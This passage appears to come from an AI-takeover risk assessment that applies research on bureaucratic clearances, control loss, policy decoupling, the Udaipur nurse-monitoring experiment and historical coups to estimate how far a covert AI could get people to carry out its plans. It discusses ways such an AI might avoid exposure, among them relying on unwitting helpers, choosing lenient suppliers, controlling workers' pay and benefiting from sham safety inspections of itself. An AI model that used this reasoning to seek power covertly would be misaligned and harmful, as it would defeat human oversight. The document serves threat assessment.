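|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.028 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.001 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The people approached are equally willing across the *p* = 0.90 row, so the chance of success falls from 0.93 to 0.02 only because a refusal becomes more dangerous. Persistence therefore helps an open planner far more than a secret one. Someone collecting 70 clearances at *p* = 0.90 can expect about eight refusals. An open planner can respond to each with another letter or meeting, but each time a secret planner is refused, somebody might raise the alarm.

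A quicker way to estimate the plan's chances is to multiply the number of clearances by (1 − *p*)/*p*, which gives the expected number of refusals, and then multiply by *d*. The result is roughly the number of exposures to expect if the plan could continue after being exposed. With eight expected refusals and *d* = 0.1, the result is 0.8, so the plan has a little under an even chance of surviving. With *d* = 0.01, it is 0.08, and the plan will probably survive.

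The number of clearances matters just as much, and many covert plans would need fewer than 70. With *p* = 0.90, a plan with ten clearances succeeds with probability 0.90 if *d* = 0.1 and 0.58 if *d* = 0.5. The figure calculated for Oakland is therefore no reason to expect a scheme that needs a landlord, a bank and a few contractors to fail.

An open planner's tries are also limited, because some refusals are final, as the veto of the Oakland training programme was. The same formula covers this if *d* stands for the chance that a refusal is final. If one refusal in ten is final, an open plan with 70 clearances at *p* = 0.90 has a 0.46 chance of success. A secret plan faces the same risk, plus the risk that a refusal exposes it. If one refusal in ten is final and, independently, one in ten exposes the plan, its chance of success falls to 0.23. The open plan's advantage is therefore smaller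 than it would be if every open refusal were harmless, but it does not disappear. The formula leaves out the fact that opponents hear about an open plan early and can organize against it.

### Unwitting helpers and easier routes

Using a single value of *d* for all 70 clearances is the least realistic part of this calculation. For people who think they are dealing with an ordinary customer, *d* may be close to zero. A landlord who turns down a tenant because of a weak credit history, for example, has no plot to report, and the AI can try the next landlord. The value of *d* is much higher for someone the AI has asked to help it gain power.

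A plan might need 65 unwitting helpers and five knowing accomplices. Each unwitting helper agrees with probability 0.90, and one refusal in a hundred exposes the plan. If the plan needed only these helpers, its chance of success would be 0.93. Each approach to a possible accomplice succeeds half the time, and half of the refusals expose the plan. If it needed only the five accomplices, its chance would be 0.13. With both groups, the chance is 0.12. Nearly all the danger to the AI comes from five of the 70 people, so an assessor should spend more effort estimating how many people would have to know about the plan than counting everyone involved.

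Agreement can lead to exposure too. An accomplice may say yes and later regret it or boast about it, and a bank may accept a customer and later notice strange payments. If each agreement has a 1 percent chance of later exposing the plan, 70 agreements cut its chance of success roughly in half. The full risk estimate covers how that risk builds up over months and years, and when it makes sense to multiply probabilities.

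Parallel routes can greatly improve the AI's odds. If two independent plans each have a 0.46 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.71. But in the simple version of the formula, exposure is the only way to fail, and if the exposure of one plan leads investigators to the other, the second plan is no use as a backup. Running both at once would also increase the number of people who might talk. Parallel routes help most when a failure doesn't prompt an investigation, as when a company goes bankrupt and nobody asks who was behind it.

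An AI could also choose whom to ask for some of its clearances. The officials in charge of the Oakland programme had to deal with the Port, the airline and the federal departments, because the law and the project required it. An AI looking for server space could compare thousands of suppliers and avoid those that ask difficult questions. An assessor would then learn very little from the average refusal rate among suppliers, since the AI would deal only with the most willing. If the AI needed approval from a national regulator or a head of state, it could not switch to a more willing one.

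The EDA's spending suggests that a planner who takes the easy approvals may give up much of the original goal. Miernyk sorted the $861 million the agency had spent on public works by the end of 1972 by purpose. Only 7 percent went to projects directly linked to a particular business that would bring jobs, as the Oakland hangar was meant to do. Another 14 percent went to projects indirectly linked to economic development. The remaining 79 percent paid for amenities, including many water and sewer systems, which towns wanted and few people opposed. Miernyk thought the towns needed them but questioned whether they were part of the agency's mission. An AI that avoided every difficult clearance might likewise collect much money and computing power without getting the factories, laws or armed forces it would need to stay in control.

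## Estimating how much of an order is carried out

After an order has every approval it needs, people lower down still have to carry it out. They may misunderstand it, ignore it or obey it only on paper. The useful figure is therefore the share of the leader's intention that turns into action, rather than the chance of a yes, as it was for approvals. Economists have modelled this share, and other researchers have measured it in company records and field experiments. It varies widely, mostly with who supervises the work and who can withhold payment.

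### Losses at each level

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that a leader's wishes fade as each layer of officials interprets them for the next. Anthony Downs's "Law of Diminishing Control," from *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), is that the larger an organization becomes, the weaker the control of the people at the top. Oliver Williamson expressed this loss of control as a formula in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967).

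Let *a* be the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate fulfils. If *a* is the same at every level and nobody repairs the losses, the share that survives *n* levels is

share carried out = *aⁿ*.

With *a* = 0.9 and five levels, the share is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the control loss is 41 percent.

| Share passed on at each level (*a*) | 3 levels | 5 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
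| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

This calculation resembles Pressman and Wildavsky's formula for clearances, but their result of 0.0006 was the chance that a programme would get through at all, whereas 0.59 is the share of the leader's order that the organization carries out. Whether that share is enough depends on the task. An advertising campaign that reaches 59 percent of its audience has largely worked, but a factory that receives 59 percent of its parts may produce nothing. An assessor therefore has to estimate both the share a step is likely to achieve and the share it needs.

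Williamson's evidence came from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and arguments along a chain. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, and opinions turned into their opposites, yet the participants often believed they had passed on everything important. In one chain, 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing of an owl, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. Reports moving up a hierarchy become distorted in the same way, so leaders also base their orders on inaccurate information.

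Bartlett's chains probably exaggerate the problem, because a manager can forward a written order unchanged and phone someone who seems to have misunderstood it. Williamson's formula leaves out such corrections. If each superior noticed and corrected half of what went wrong one level down, *a* would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, and the share surviving five levels would rise from 0.59 to 0.77. Nobody had measured *a*, either, and Alexander found the same weakness in the Oakland calculation.

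Control loss wastes effort, but a larger organization can still get more done than a smaller one. Suppose every manager has five subordinates. Five levels below the leader there are 5⁵ = 3,125 workers, and with *a* = 0.9 they do the intended work of about 1,845. An organization one level shorter has 625 workers, who do the intended work of about 410. The larger organization loses a bigger share of its effort but gets more than four times as much done. In Williamson's model, growth stops being worthwhile only when the extra work is worth less than the extra wages. An AI with plenty of money could accept the waste and hire more people than the job should need, although each extra person in a secret plan is one more who might reveal it.

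Another remedy is to remove levels. If each manager had 15 subordinates instead of five, three levels would be enough for 3,375 workers. Each manager would have less time for each subordinate, so *a* would probably fall, but the flatter organization would lose less overall as long as *a* stayed above about 0.84. Human managers soon reach a limit on how many people they can supervise. An AI that could talk to thousands of people at once could go well beyond that limit, provided that its own copies passed on its orders faithfully. It could avoid the losses that come from retelling more easily than any other losses in a hierarchy. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-5 directs builders without foremen who might reinterpret its instructions.

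But Williamson noted that control loss occurs even when subordinates share their superior's goals, and is greater when they don't. Sending every worker the same clear message does not reduce the additional loss caused by differing goals.

### Discretion at the front line

The political scientist Michael Lipsky studied people such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). These workers have too many cases, too little time and vague or conflicting goals, so they develop routines to cope. A police officer cannot stop every speeding driver and has to choose which ones to stop. A welfare worker may spend longer on the clients who are easiest to help. Lipsky argued that these choices together are in effect the policy the public receives, whatever the legislature wrote.

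Superiors cannot remove this discretion by writing more rules, because the work needs judgement. Trade unions have long known that employees can bring an office almost to a standstill by following every rule exactly. An AI that persuaded a minister to speed up building permits would still depend on the clerks who decide which applications to open first and which to treat as incomplete.

People with little formal authority can have a lot of power over how much of an order is carried out. *The Policy Implementation Process* (Van Meter and Van Horn, 1975) cites research on attendants in mental hospitals, maintenance workers in factories and even prison inmates, all of whom affected how their organizations ran. They gain influence by controlling information, equipment or access to other people. Their superiors often know little about what they do, and sometimes prefer not to know.

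Local officials can also use a loosely worded rule for their own purposes. In 1965 the US Congress voted money to educate disadvantaged children. The law and the early regulations did not specify which programmes qualified, and many state officials had expected general aid for all schools. According to a federal official, at least one state defined a disadvantaged pupil as one lacking skills in art, music and physical education. It tested its pupils, found that nearly all of them were disadvantaged, and spent the money on those three subjects. The federal government later corrected much of this with clearer regulations that required work on basic skills such as reading and mathematics, and the state changed its criteria.

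Van Meter and Van Horn focused on two features of a policy to explain when officials carry it out faithfully. The first is how much it departs from earlier policy and requires the organization itself to change. The second is how far the people carrying it out agree with its goals. They expected small changes with wide agreement to go best and large changes with little agreement to go worst. They also expected agreement to matter more than the size of the change, so a large change that everyone supports should go better than a small one that people are still fighting over.

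Their main example of a large change with wide agreement is the conversion of American factories to arms production after the attack on Pearl Harbor, which is close to the precedent *AI 2027* uses for its special economic zones. People at every level supported the wartime conversion, after an attack that nobody could doubt. If only the leaders in the scenario believe the AIs' warnings about enemy weapons, the zones are a large change with little agreement, and the wartime record is a poor guide. If the public and the civil service believe the warnings too, it is a much better one. How fast the factories go up therefore depends heavily on how many officials below the Cabinet share the fear.

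The two political scientists add other conditions:

- The people doing the work have to understand what the policy requires, and they need consistent instructions.
- They need enough money, time and trained staff.
- Local economic and political conditions must not work against the policy.
- Somebody must be able to reward or punish them.

The last condition is much easier to meet inside one organization, where superiors can hire, promote and dismiss. A federal agency has none of these powers over a city council. It can offer advice and money and threaten to withdraw the money, but it rarely does so, because withdrawing it would damage the only partner the agency has in the area. An AI that worked through independent contractors and friendly officials would have the same difficulty, because if it cut off a disappointing partner, it would lose whatever that partner was still doing for it.

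People who hate an order may refuse it openly, while those who dislike it less tend to evade it quietly, which Van Meter and Van Horn consider more common. Quiet evaders may cause an AI more trouble than open opponents. The AI could replace someone who refused on the first day, but it might build the rest of its plan on work that an evader had only pretended to do.

All of this comes from a review of earlier research, which presents it as a set of hypotheses to test. It helps an assessor rank steps by difficulty but gives no figure for *a*.

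### Policies adopted for show

Leaders sometimes announce a policy they do not intend to carry out. The best-known explanation is John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which grew out of their work on schools. Organizations need the approval of governments, investors and the public, and they get it by adopting the policies that respectable organizations are supposed to have, even if those policies don't suit the daily work. A school, for example, can adopt the official standard and let teachers teach as before. This is called decoupling, and it can last for years because it protects the school's reputation without disturbing its classrooms.

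*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) measured decoupling in a large sample. In the late 1980s, investors were pressing American companies to show that managers served their shareholders. One way to show this was to announce a share buyback, in which a company uses spare cash to buy its own shares. The announcement usually raises the share price. But a buyback plan sets no date for the purchases, so a company can announce one and then buy few shares or none.

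The 412 large and medium-sized US companies in the sample adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Westphal and Zajac tracked purchases under each plan for up to five years after its announcement. On average, companies bought about 9 percent of the shares available under a plan each year.

That figure is an annual rate, not the share of each plan that companies eventually completed. A company that bought 9 percent of the shares remaining in its plan every year would have bought about 38 percent of the planned total after five years. The study reports a similar figure for companies that shared a director with a company in the sample. Their plans from the past five years had led to purchases of about 41 percent of the planned shares, on average.

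Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board, measured by factors such as how many directors had joined after the chief executive and whether the chief executive also chaired the board. Executives had a reason to hold back, since they could no longer spend cash that went to shareholders. The effect was statistically clear but small. A typical increase in the chief executive's power was associated with purchases about 0.4 percentage points lower per year, against the average of 9. Companies also bought less if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left plans unfulfilled, especially if the chief executive was powerful. Westphal and Zajac conclude that executives learn from one another that they can get away with leaving plans unfulfilled.

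In related work, the same two researchers found that the stock market rewarded such announcements even when companies did not follow through, and that 54 percent of the plans to tie chief executives' pay to long-term performance had never led to an award of shares.

However, a buyback plan is weaker than an order because it only permits managers to buy, and a company may later need its cash for a lawsuit or a price war. The 9 percent is therefore better treated as evidence about announcements than as a rate of disobedience. An AI would often have only an announcement to rely on. If it persuaded a chief executive to declare a new policy in public, the executive could accept the praise and do very little.

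Decoupling can be deliberate or unplanned. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers did it on purpose, taking advantage of what outsiders could not see. In other companies, local managers dealt with contradictory demands as each one came up, and the result, which nobody had planned, did not match the official policy. More openness would make deliberate decoupling harder, but it would not help managers satisfy demands that conflict.

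People can also follow a policy exactly and still achieve nothing with it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means–ends decoupling. They distinguish it from policy–practice decoupling, the failure to follow an adopted rule. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, call policy–practice decoupling the "classic" notion. Bromley and Powell argue that demands for accountability push organizations to match their practices to their policies, so more of the remaining failures are means–ends failures.

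An AI could run into both kinds. Suppose it gets an ally appointed as head of a government agency. The staff attend the new head's meetings, rename their projects to match the new priorities and carry on with the old ones. Or suppose it wins a contract that requires a supplier to inspect every component, and the supplier sends signed inspection forms without opening the boxes. In each case the AI appears to have power, and it may not discover otherwise until it needs the agency to act or the component to work. If the supplier did inspect every component as ordered, but the order named the wrong defect, the machine built from those components would still be broken.

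Decoupling obstructs an AI where it needs other people to do real work, such as building, guarding or enforcing. It hardly matters for steps that need only a signature or a convincing appearance. For example, a company that exists only on paper can still open a bank account or sign a lease if its documents satisfy the bank and the landlord. If the policy is a safety inspection of the AI itself, an inspection done only for show helps the AI by adding to the defenders' delay.

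### When a paper policy becomes real

A policy that began as a formality does not always remain one. *The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010) describes an urban American elementary school where accountability rules had long had little influence on classrooms until a new principal began to enforce them. Teachers lost the routines they had relied on, no longer knew what counted as good work, and organized against her. Hallett uses the term "recoupling" for the process by which practice comes to match a policy that people had ignored.

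So an assessor should recognize that a rule that exists only on paper may still be useful to an AI. It gives whoever wants to enforce it later a legal basis, a budget line or a form that already collects the needed information. An AI that could wait might accumulate such rules while they had no noticeable effect and nobody objected, then help an official determined to enforce them into the right post. But at the school, enforcement produced open conflict among people who had tolerated the rule for years, and such conflict can attract attention that an AI acting covertly would want to avoid.

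Stricter enforcement also doesn't always change everyday work. Duncan examines how school principals carry out state-required teacher evaluations. The evaluations take place, and teachers use the approved methods while the principal is in the room. But to spare teachers stress, principals often let them, and sometimes help them, put on what the study calls a "dog and pony show", which differs from their ordinary lessons. Anyone who checked the evaluation records would find the policy in force at every school.

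### The nurses of Udaipur

One objection is that an AI running as many copies could watch everyone, reading every report and looking through every camera, which a human director cannot do. Much of the research on control loss and discretion assumes that superiors are short of time and information, which might not be true of an AI.

*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports an experiment that tested the effect of closer monitoring. In Udaipur district, in the Indian state of Rajasthan, the government ran small rural health centres staffed by nurses. A survey in 2002–03 found the centres closed 56 percent of the time during official hours, mostly because the nurse had not come to work. Seva Mandir, a local charity, agreed with the district administration to monitor the nurses' attendance.

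The experiment had two parts, and the researchers chose the monitored centres at random:

- Among centres with one nurse, Seva Mandir monitored 33 every Monday and left 39 unmonitored for comparison. The district had ordered every nurse to be at her centre on Mondays.
- Among centres with a second nurse on a yearly contract, it monitored the second nurse at 16 centres on three days a week and left 12 for comparison.

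Each monitored nurse had to sign a register on the wall three times a day and stamp it with a machine that printed the date and time. The machine was protected by a password and locked in a case. In February 2006 the district's chief medical officer announced that a nurse who was absent for more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and would face suspension if she did this for a second month. To find out who was really at work, the researchers also sent people on unannounced visits to take dated photographs.

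The scheme worked well for about six months. From May to October 2006, visitors to the one-nurse centres found the nurse present on 59 percent of monitored days, compared with 30 percent at the unmonitored centres. From November to the following June, the figure was 43 percent in both groups. The second nurses' attendance stayed higher for longer, perhaps because they were new and on temporary contracts. But they too came in less often on monitored days, falling from over 60 percent in May 2006 to about 30 percent in July 2007, when they were no more likely to be at work than the unmonitored nurses.

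The registers show how this happened. As real attendance fell, nurses reported more "exempt days", when official duties kept them away from the centre, and more days with a broken machine, while recorded absence did not rise. Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall, which nurses had told Seva Mandir they would do. A nurse with a broken machine could not stamp her attendance, and she could get a replacement only if she was at the centre when the monitor came, so she could avoid being monitored by staying away.

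A nurse needed her superiors' help to get exempt days. Only the larger health centres that supervised the nurses could check whether an exemption was genuine, and they also paid the salaries. Official meetings had not increased, but fieldwork such as "surveys" and "immunization work" had, and nobody could verify it. The supervisors were either handing out these excuses or accepting invented ones. They refused to show the researchers their own lists of exempt days.

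Banerjee and colleagues think the supervisors could hardly reject the scheme, since it was the district head's idea, but did not want to enforce it because the nurses were complaining to them. Cancelling it would have been embarrassing, since it asked nurses only to come to work half the time. Granting exemptions solved the problem for everyone inside the administration, and because the supervisors had followed the rules on paper, the district head had no grounds to discipline anyone.

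Seva Mandir sent the chief medical officer figures and graphs showing that exempt days were increasing, but the penalties still lapsed. An AI in Seva Mandir's position could have produced the graphs sooner and spotted suspicious excuses more accurately, but that would not have saved the scheme, because the officials receiving the information did not want to act.

The experiment also shows a clear case of means–ends decoupling. Even in the months when more nurses came to work, the number of patients did not rise. Most people in the area had already turned to private practitioners and traditional healers, and many distrusted the nurses.

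### When the monitor also pays

Seva Mandir had tried monitoring before, with much better results. Teachers in the single-teacher village schools it ran were absent 44 percent of the time. According to the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action, the charity gave teachers cameras with tamper-proof date and time stamps. Teachers had to take a picture with their pupils at the start and end of each day, and were paid according to the days recorded. Absence fell by half, and test scores rose.

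The main difference was who acted on the attendance records. In the schools, the charity that checked the photographs also paid the teachers, so no supervisor could prevent an absence from reducing a teacher's wage. In the health centres, the charity collected the records, but other people decided what to do about them. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that such incentives quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over how to apply them. That conclusion may be too broad, since it comes from one district, where the nurses were government employees and the supervisors had to go on working with them. But technology doesn't easily explain the contrast between the two schemes, since both used simple devices to record a time and date.

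For an AI, controlling workers' pay therefore matters at least as much as being able to watch them. An AI that secretly owned a company could pay contractors for each task it had verified, which would put it in a position like the charity's in the schools. If it instead had influence over a ministry, it would depend on managers with their own reasons to be lenient, as the charity did in the health centres. Most of the large organizations in takeover scenarios, such as armies and regulators, are like the ministry until the AI can replace their managers.

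Workers can mislead even a system that has no supervisors. Ride-hailing software tracks every car, assigns every trip and calculates every payment. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were switching off their apps together shortly before flights landed. The software detected a shortage and raised the fare, and the drivers then switched their apps back on. The software measured the number of available drivers accurately, but it could not detect that the drivers had agreed to create the shortage.

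Employers can respond to such tricks. After the nurses began breaking their machines, new rules in September 2007 required them to take a broken machine to a nearby office themselves and collect it within three days. An AI could probably make such changes much faster than a charity could, and each would close one loophole. The nurses and drivers would keep looking for others, and by late 2026 they could ask an AI system for ideas.

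### Which losses monitoring would remove

It helps to split the share carried out into two parts. Let *r* be the share of an order that reaches the front line intact, and *w* the share of that which staff are willing and able to carry out. Then

share carried out = *r* × *w*.

Suppose a human director's order passes through five levels with *a* = 0.9, so *r* = 0.59, and suppose *w* = 0.7. The organization then does 41 percent of what the director wanted. An AI that instructed every worker directly might raise *r* to 0.98 and the total to 69 percent. These values are illustrative, but the total can never exceed *w*, however well an AI communicates. To raise *w*, the AI has to change what people are willing or able to do.

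| Source of loss | Would better monitoring remove it? |
|---|---|
| Managers distort the order as they pass it on | Largely, if the AI instructs staff directly |
| Superiors do not know what staff are doing | Largely, where cameras and records show the work |
| Reports arrive too late to correct mistakes | Largely |
| Staff lack the time, skill or equipment | No, but the AI would learn of it sooner |
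| Staff supply false data | Partly, if an independent check exists |
| Staff refuse together | No, unless the AI can replace them |
| Supervisors grant exemptions | No, unless the AI controls pay and dismissal |
| Staff obey, but the order misses its purpose | No, unless the AI measures the result as well as the work |

False data is the hardest of these to judge. In Udaipur, the registers showed steady recorded absence and a growing amount of fieldwork. The truth came from unannounced visits by people who had no reason to protect the nurses. An AI would need a similar independent source. Cameras and sensors could provide one for work that is easy to see, such as pouring concrete. They are much less useful for judging how hard an official is pressing a case, or whether a part needs another month of tests, as an engineer claims.

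How well a shared refusal works depends on how easily the workers could be replaced. The AI could dismiss one driver who switched off the app, but if it dismissed every driver at the airport, nobody would be left to collect the passengers. Workers with rare skills would be even harder to replace. Their refusal could obstruct the AI even if they did not know they were working for one and were only holding out for better pay.

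Monitoring also creates problems for an AI that wants to stay hidden. Somebody has to approve, install and maintain the equipment, which adds clearances to the plan. People who notice unusually close surveillance may ask who wants it and why. A plan that relied on unwitting helpers would lose part of its advantage if they became curious about their employer.

The estimate should also depend on how long the step lasts. The nurses' supervisors took about six months to undo the scheme, and until then attendance at the monitored one-nurse centres was roughly double that at the others. An AI that needed an organization to obey it for a single task lasting a few weeks might finish before the exemptions began. If it needed a factory to run or an army to obey for several years, the later figures from Udaipur would be a better guide than the early ones.

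## Choosing historical cases to compare with

A president of the United States can give orders to millions of people but carries out almost none of them himself. Similarly, an AI working through people could make plans and send messages but would do little of the work itself. The political scientist Richard Neustadt studied what happens to a president's orders in *Presidential Power* (1960), and his conditions for obedience are a useful checklist for comparing other cases.

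### When an order carries itself out

Neustadt, who had worked in Harry Truman's White House, reported Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. Neustadt wanted to know when something does happen. He called an order self-executing if people carry it out without further bargaining or persuasion, and he found five conditions for this:

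1. The president is plainly behind the order.
2. Its meaning is clear.
3. Many people know that he has given it.
4. Those who receive it control everything they need to carry it out.
5. They accept his right to give it.

He drew these from three cases: Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur in 1951, Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, and Eisenhower's use of troops to desegregate a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957. People obeyed all three orders. But each order came only after softer methods had failed, and none achieved the president's larger aim. The Supreme Court gave the steel mills back to their owners within two months. Soldiers got nine black students into the school in Little Rock, but a year later the governor closed the city's high schools.

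A covert AI would have trouble meeting the first, third and fifth conditions, because they depend on people knowing who is giving the order. It could have an official give the order, but then it would depend on that official. It could also pay people, since a contractor does not have to accept a customer's right to rule. The checklist therefore suits steps where an AI would act through someone's authority, and the earlier calculations for approvals suit steps where it would buy something.

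A good case for comparison involves a leader who depended on others to act, and has a record of both what the leader ordered and what people did. It should also match the step being studied in its secrecy and in whether the leader wanted people to build something, stop something or use force.

### Orders from a losing side

On 19 March 1945, with Allied armies inside Germany, Hitler ordered the destruction of everything in the country that the enemy could use, including railways, bridges, factories and stores. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, travelled around urging army commanders and regional party chiefs to hold back. At the end of the month he persuaded Hitler to sign a second decree, which put Speer's ministry in charge of the industrial demolitions and allowed it to disable factories temporarily instead of destroying them. Retreating troops blew up many bridges, but most of the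 factories survived.

Nobody doubted that the order came from Hitler or what he meant by it. But some of the people who received it lacked explosives or transport, and nearly all of them expected to outlive the regime and would need the bridges and power stations afterwards. Neustadt's list has no condition about whether recipients expect the government to survive, because American officials in the 1950s did not expect theirs to disappear within weeks.

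Much of this story comes from Speer, who told it at his trial in Nuremberg and again in his memoirs. Historians have since concluded that he exaggerated his part. The order largely failed, but it is much less certain that Speer's obstruction was the cause. Factory owners, mayors and officers had their own reasons to save what they could, and the Allies often arrived before anyone could carry out the order.

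In August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and announced that he was ill. They included the vice-president, the head of the KGB and the ministers of defence and the interior, so they commanded most of the armed force in the country. They sent tanks into Moscow but did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. Yeltsin climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called the takeover illegal, and state television showed the scene on the news that evening.

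The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup planned to storm the parliament and had the means to do it, but their right to order the assault was in dispute, and each tried to leave responsibility for the order to the others. Commanders remembered that politicians had disowned earlier crackdowns and left the army to take the blame. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit balked at the assault, other commanders waited to see who would win, and the defence minister withdrew the troops on 21 August.

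### One night in Seoul

South Korea's failed martial law is unusually well documented because courts and prosecutors have spent two years examining the events of one night. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly could end it with a majority vote, so Yoon needed to stop the members from meeting. In its ruling, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), the Constitutional Court found that he phoned the national police chief six times and told the army to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Police sealed off the Assembly, and soldiers landed by helicopter and broke windows to get in. Some members climbed over the walls, and at 01:02 the Assembly voted to lift martial law. Yoon complied about six hours after his declaration.

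Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, lists the people who got in his way:

- Colonel Kim Moon-sang controlled the airspace over Seoul. The helicopter crews could not explain clearly why they needed to cross it, so he refused them three times, which delayed them by 40 minutes.
- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring members out of the building. He told the troops following him to wait on the far side of a bridge.
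- Seven military lawyers objected to seizing the election commission's servers.
- A lawyer in the Army's 1st Corps reported that martial law was unconstitutional, and the corps sent no troops.
- The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored a phone call from Yoon telling him to help with arrests.

The helicopters arrived at 23:40, 82 minutes before the vote. Without the delay, the soldiers would have had about two hours. Nobody can know whether the extra time would have been enough, since the soldiers who arrived avoided violence. The Constitutional Court thought the vote was possible only because the public resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

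Few of these people refused everything. The police chief sent officers to the Assembly but did not arrest its members. A lawmaker told The Korea Times (2024) that soldiers took no servers from the election commission because they "essentially refused orders". But the Constitutional Court found that soldiers had entered the building, confiscated the phones of staff on duty and recorded the computer systems. Most of the plan's early steps went ahead, and resistance grew as the orders came closer to using force on members of parliament.

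Cho's case shows how hard it can be to classify such behaviour. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that the defence ministry gave him a medal in September 2025 for refusing illegal orders. In August 2026 a second team of special prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, the prosecutors say he assembled a special task force, had it carry blank ammunition and sent units towards the Assembly with batons. Cho says he thought the operation was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and that he deliberately kept his troops back. The first team of prosecutors had accepted that his response was passive or amounted to refusal.

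The most senior officers mostly obeyed. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between 9 and 18 years in prison for sending troops and organizing arrest teams, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Yoon had received a life sentence in February. Financial News' *"Insurrection Ringleader" Yoon Suk Yeol Given Life at First Trial* (2026) reported that the judges counted the imprecise planning and the failure of most of the plans in his favour. With better preparation, the martial law attempt might therefore have ended differently. The appeal court will rule on Yoon's case on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

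The same armed forces had carried out a secret order from Yoon weeks earlier. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court sentenced him to 23 years for having drones sent covertly to Pyongyang around October 2024, to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that one drone crashed and gave away military secrets. Flying drones over a hostile country takes few people, most of whom could see it as ordinary military work, whereas dragging members out of a parliament takes many people and has a purpose that is hard to miss.

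The Korea Daily's *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders* contrasts the reluctant troops of 2024 with the 1st Airborne Brigade, which played a pivotal part in the coup of 12 December 1979. It attributes the difference to a generation of soldiers who judge the situation for themselves. By 2024, South Korea had also been a democracy for decades, and the whole country was watching on live video. An assessor who used only the 2024 case would overestimate how often soldiers refuse orders in countries or decades without these conditions.

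### A leader misled by his own informants

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 failed differently, because the troops did cross the border as ordered. Adam Elkus writes in The New Atlantis that Vladimir Putin planned it largely in secret with a few hardliners, leaving out many of his military and policy advisers. He wanted his agents in Ukraine to supply intelligence, line up collaborators and stir up unrest before the army arrived. But informants told spies what they wanted to hear, the spies did the same for senior officers, and the officers for Putin. Nobody around him had the power to contradict him, so he wrongly expected a weak defence.

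Secrecy made this worse. It kept out the people who might have corrected the plan, and many Russian soldiers were poorly prepared because they learned only at the last moment that they were going to war. Elkus also mentions bad military planning and bad luck but does not try to separate their effects from those of the false reports.

An AI could check reports against satellite images, phone records and prices, and it would have no advisers afraid of losing their jobs. But agents who are paid for good news would still have a reason to invent it. The Russian case is a closer match than the Korean one for a step that depends on secret agents, such as recruiting collaborators in a ministry.

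### A few hundred Spaniards

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover* describes three contrary cases, in which commanders conquered large territories with small forces. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire between 1519 and 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports that gave Portugal control over much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

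Kokotajlo argues that an AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. He thinks the Europeans' weapons were better, but not overwhelmingly so, and that 500 local warriors with the same equipment would not have conquered Mexico. He says the commanders also had a diplomatic advantage. They knew whom to ally with and when they could get away with breaking a promise, perhaps because their countrymen had done this sort of thing before. He suggests that an AI takeover might look like a war between two groups of people, in which one group takes advice from AIs that end up in charge.

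The troop numbers support his point about diplomacy, but they also show that "a few hundred men conquered an empire" is misleading. In the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, roughly 1 percent of his army, and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The people of Tlaxcala had been considering a revolt against the Aztecs before he arrived. Some historians, notably Matthew Restall in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), describe the war as largely one among indigenous peoples, who used the Spaniards and were used by them. Cortés joined and helped organize an attack that many of his allies already wanted, so he did not have to make 100,000 warriors obey him. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

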